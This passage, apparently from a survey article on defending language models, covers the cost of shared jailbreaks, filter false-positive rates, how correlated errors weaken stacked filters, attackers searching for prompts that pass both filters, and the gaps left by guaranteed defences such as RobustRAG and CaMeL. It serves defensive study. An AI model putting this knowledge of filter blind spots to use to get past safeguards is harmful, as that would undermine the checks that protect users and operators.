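This argument is strongest when every attacker must repeat the work. If one person spends $1,000 finding a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 others, the cost is about $1 each. Keeping the method secret may not help for long either. Carlini and colleagues note that another team discovered the flaw in OpenAI's API at about the same time as they did. Zhou and colleagues recommend that adaptive evaluations report the computing power and number of queries used, so that readers can judge which attackers could carry out the attack.

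### Rare attacks and combined filters

Even a filter that withstands adaptive attacks can be hard to use if harmful requests are rare. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and that a filter catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.5 per cent, it also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 1.9 per cent of the flagged requests are harmful. Catching all 100 would raise this share to about 2 per cent, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent would raise it to about 16 per cent. When attacks are this rare, a developer who wants reliable warnings gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

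A second filter can help in two ways, depending on how the developer combines it with the first. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the request | 0.5% | About 10,000 |
| Block only if both filters flag it | 14.5% | About 25 |

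The first rule suits a developer who must stop nearly every attack, and the second suits one who wants to avoid disturbing customers. The 0.5 per cent comes from multiplying the two miss rates, 5 and 10 per cent, which is correct only if the mistakes are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters learned from similar examples, a request that fools one is more likely to fool the other. Suppose the first filter misses 5 per cent of the requests it should block. If the second misses half of those, together they miss 2.5 per cent, five times the 0.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. If the second misses all of them, the total remains 5 per cent and the second filter adds no protection.

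An attacker can also search for a request that gets past both filters. The miss rates were measured on a set of test requests, and an attacker can use others. Developers can make this search harder by combining layers that examine different things, as Anthropic did with its probe and separate classifier.

### What a guarantee covers

Refusal training and most filters are based on observed behaviour, whereas some defences guarantee a particular property under certain assumptions. Zhou and colleagues describe several for language models. RobustRAG answers a question separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. Erase-and-Check erases parts of a prompt and checks what is left, to look for harmful prompts disguised by added text. Cryptographic inference lets a provider run a model without seeing the customer's prompt.

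| Defence | What it guarantees | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | A limit on how much one training record can change the model | Facts repeated in many records, and guesses from text that a user supplies |
| Hashes | A file has not changed since its maintainer recorded the hash | Files that were already malicious |
| CaMeL | Untrusted content cannot add steps to the agent's plan | False information in that content, and malicious prompts pasted in by the user |
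| RobustRAG | A limited number of corrupted passages cannot change the answer | A larger number of corrupted passages |
| Erase-and-Check | Detection of harmful prompts with added attack text up to a set length | Longer additions and other kinds of jailbreak |
| Cryptographic inference | The provider cannot read the prompt | Harmful answers and memorized training data |

A new attack overturns a guarantee only if it breaks one of its assumptions. But a guarantee requires a precise statement of what must not happen, and nobody has precisely defined a harmful request for every case. Developers therefore still need defences based on observed behaviour for most safety problems.

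Defences that offer guarantees can also be slow. Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, a system for cryptographic inference, took about five minutes to generate each token with a model of 7 billion weights. Specialized processors that isolate the computation from the rest of the machine slow most requests by less than 7 per cent, but customers must trust the hardware. Customers can use either method only if the provider installs it.

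A guarantee for one part of a system may not hold for the whole. If a company trains a model with differential privacy and then adds an output filter that blocks passages from the training data, each blocked answer may confirm that a passage was in the data. This is the information that differential privacy was meant to hide, and it can leak even though the model itself still meets its guarantee. None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested how defences in different layers work together.

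### Choosing defences for privacy threats

A defence can be effective in general and still be useless to a particular company. Bellemans and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as holidays. Privacy tools often let people correct or delete the information a company stores about them, but if the chatbot invents a false statement about an employee, there is no stored record to correct. Deleting the answer does little, because the chatbot may invent something similar the next time someone asks.

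A company's options for defence depend on what it controls. If it uses another company's model through an API, it cannot apply differential privacy, which requires control of training. It can still change the prompts and documents the model receives, or check the answers. A company that trains its own model has more options but has to pay for them.

Bellemans and colleagues argue that existing guidance rarely makes these distinctions. It tends to match defences to broad types of threat, although threats of the same type can have different causes. For example, leaked and invented personal data both count as disclosure. The guidance often recommends collecting less data as a first step, but this does not address statements that the model made up.

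In one cited study, researchers used three published methods to select defences for a robotaxi service. None gave enough help with the final choice. The methods also treated each threat separately, although a defence against one threat can create another.

Bellemans and colleagues propose a guide for choosing defences that starts with the precise cause of a threat. For each possible defence, engineers should record whether it requires control of the training data, the weights or only the prompts, how much it reduces the model's usefulness, and what else it assumes. They should discard the defences their company cannot use, then rank the rest, and state openly if none is adequate. The guide should also fit into engineers' existing methods and be easy to update as new attacks appear. The team has not yet built the full guide or tested it with engineers.
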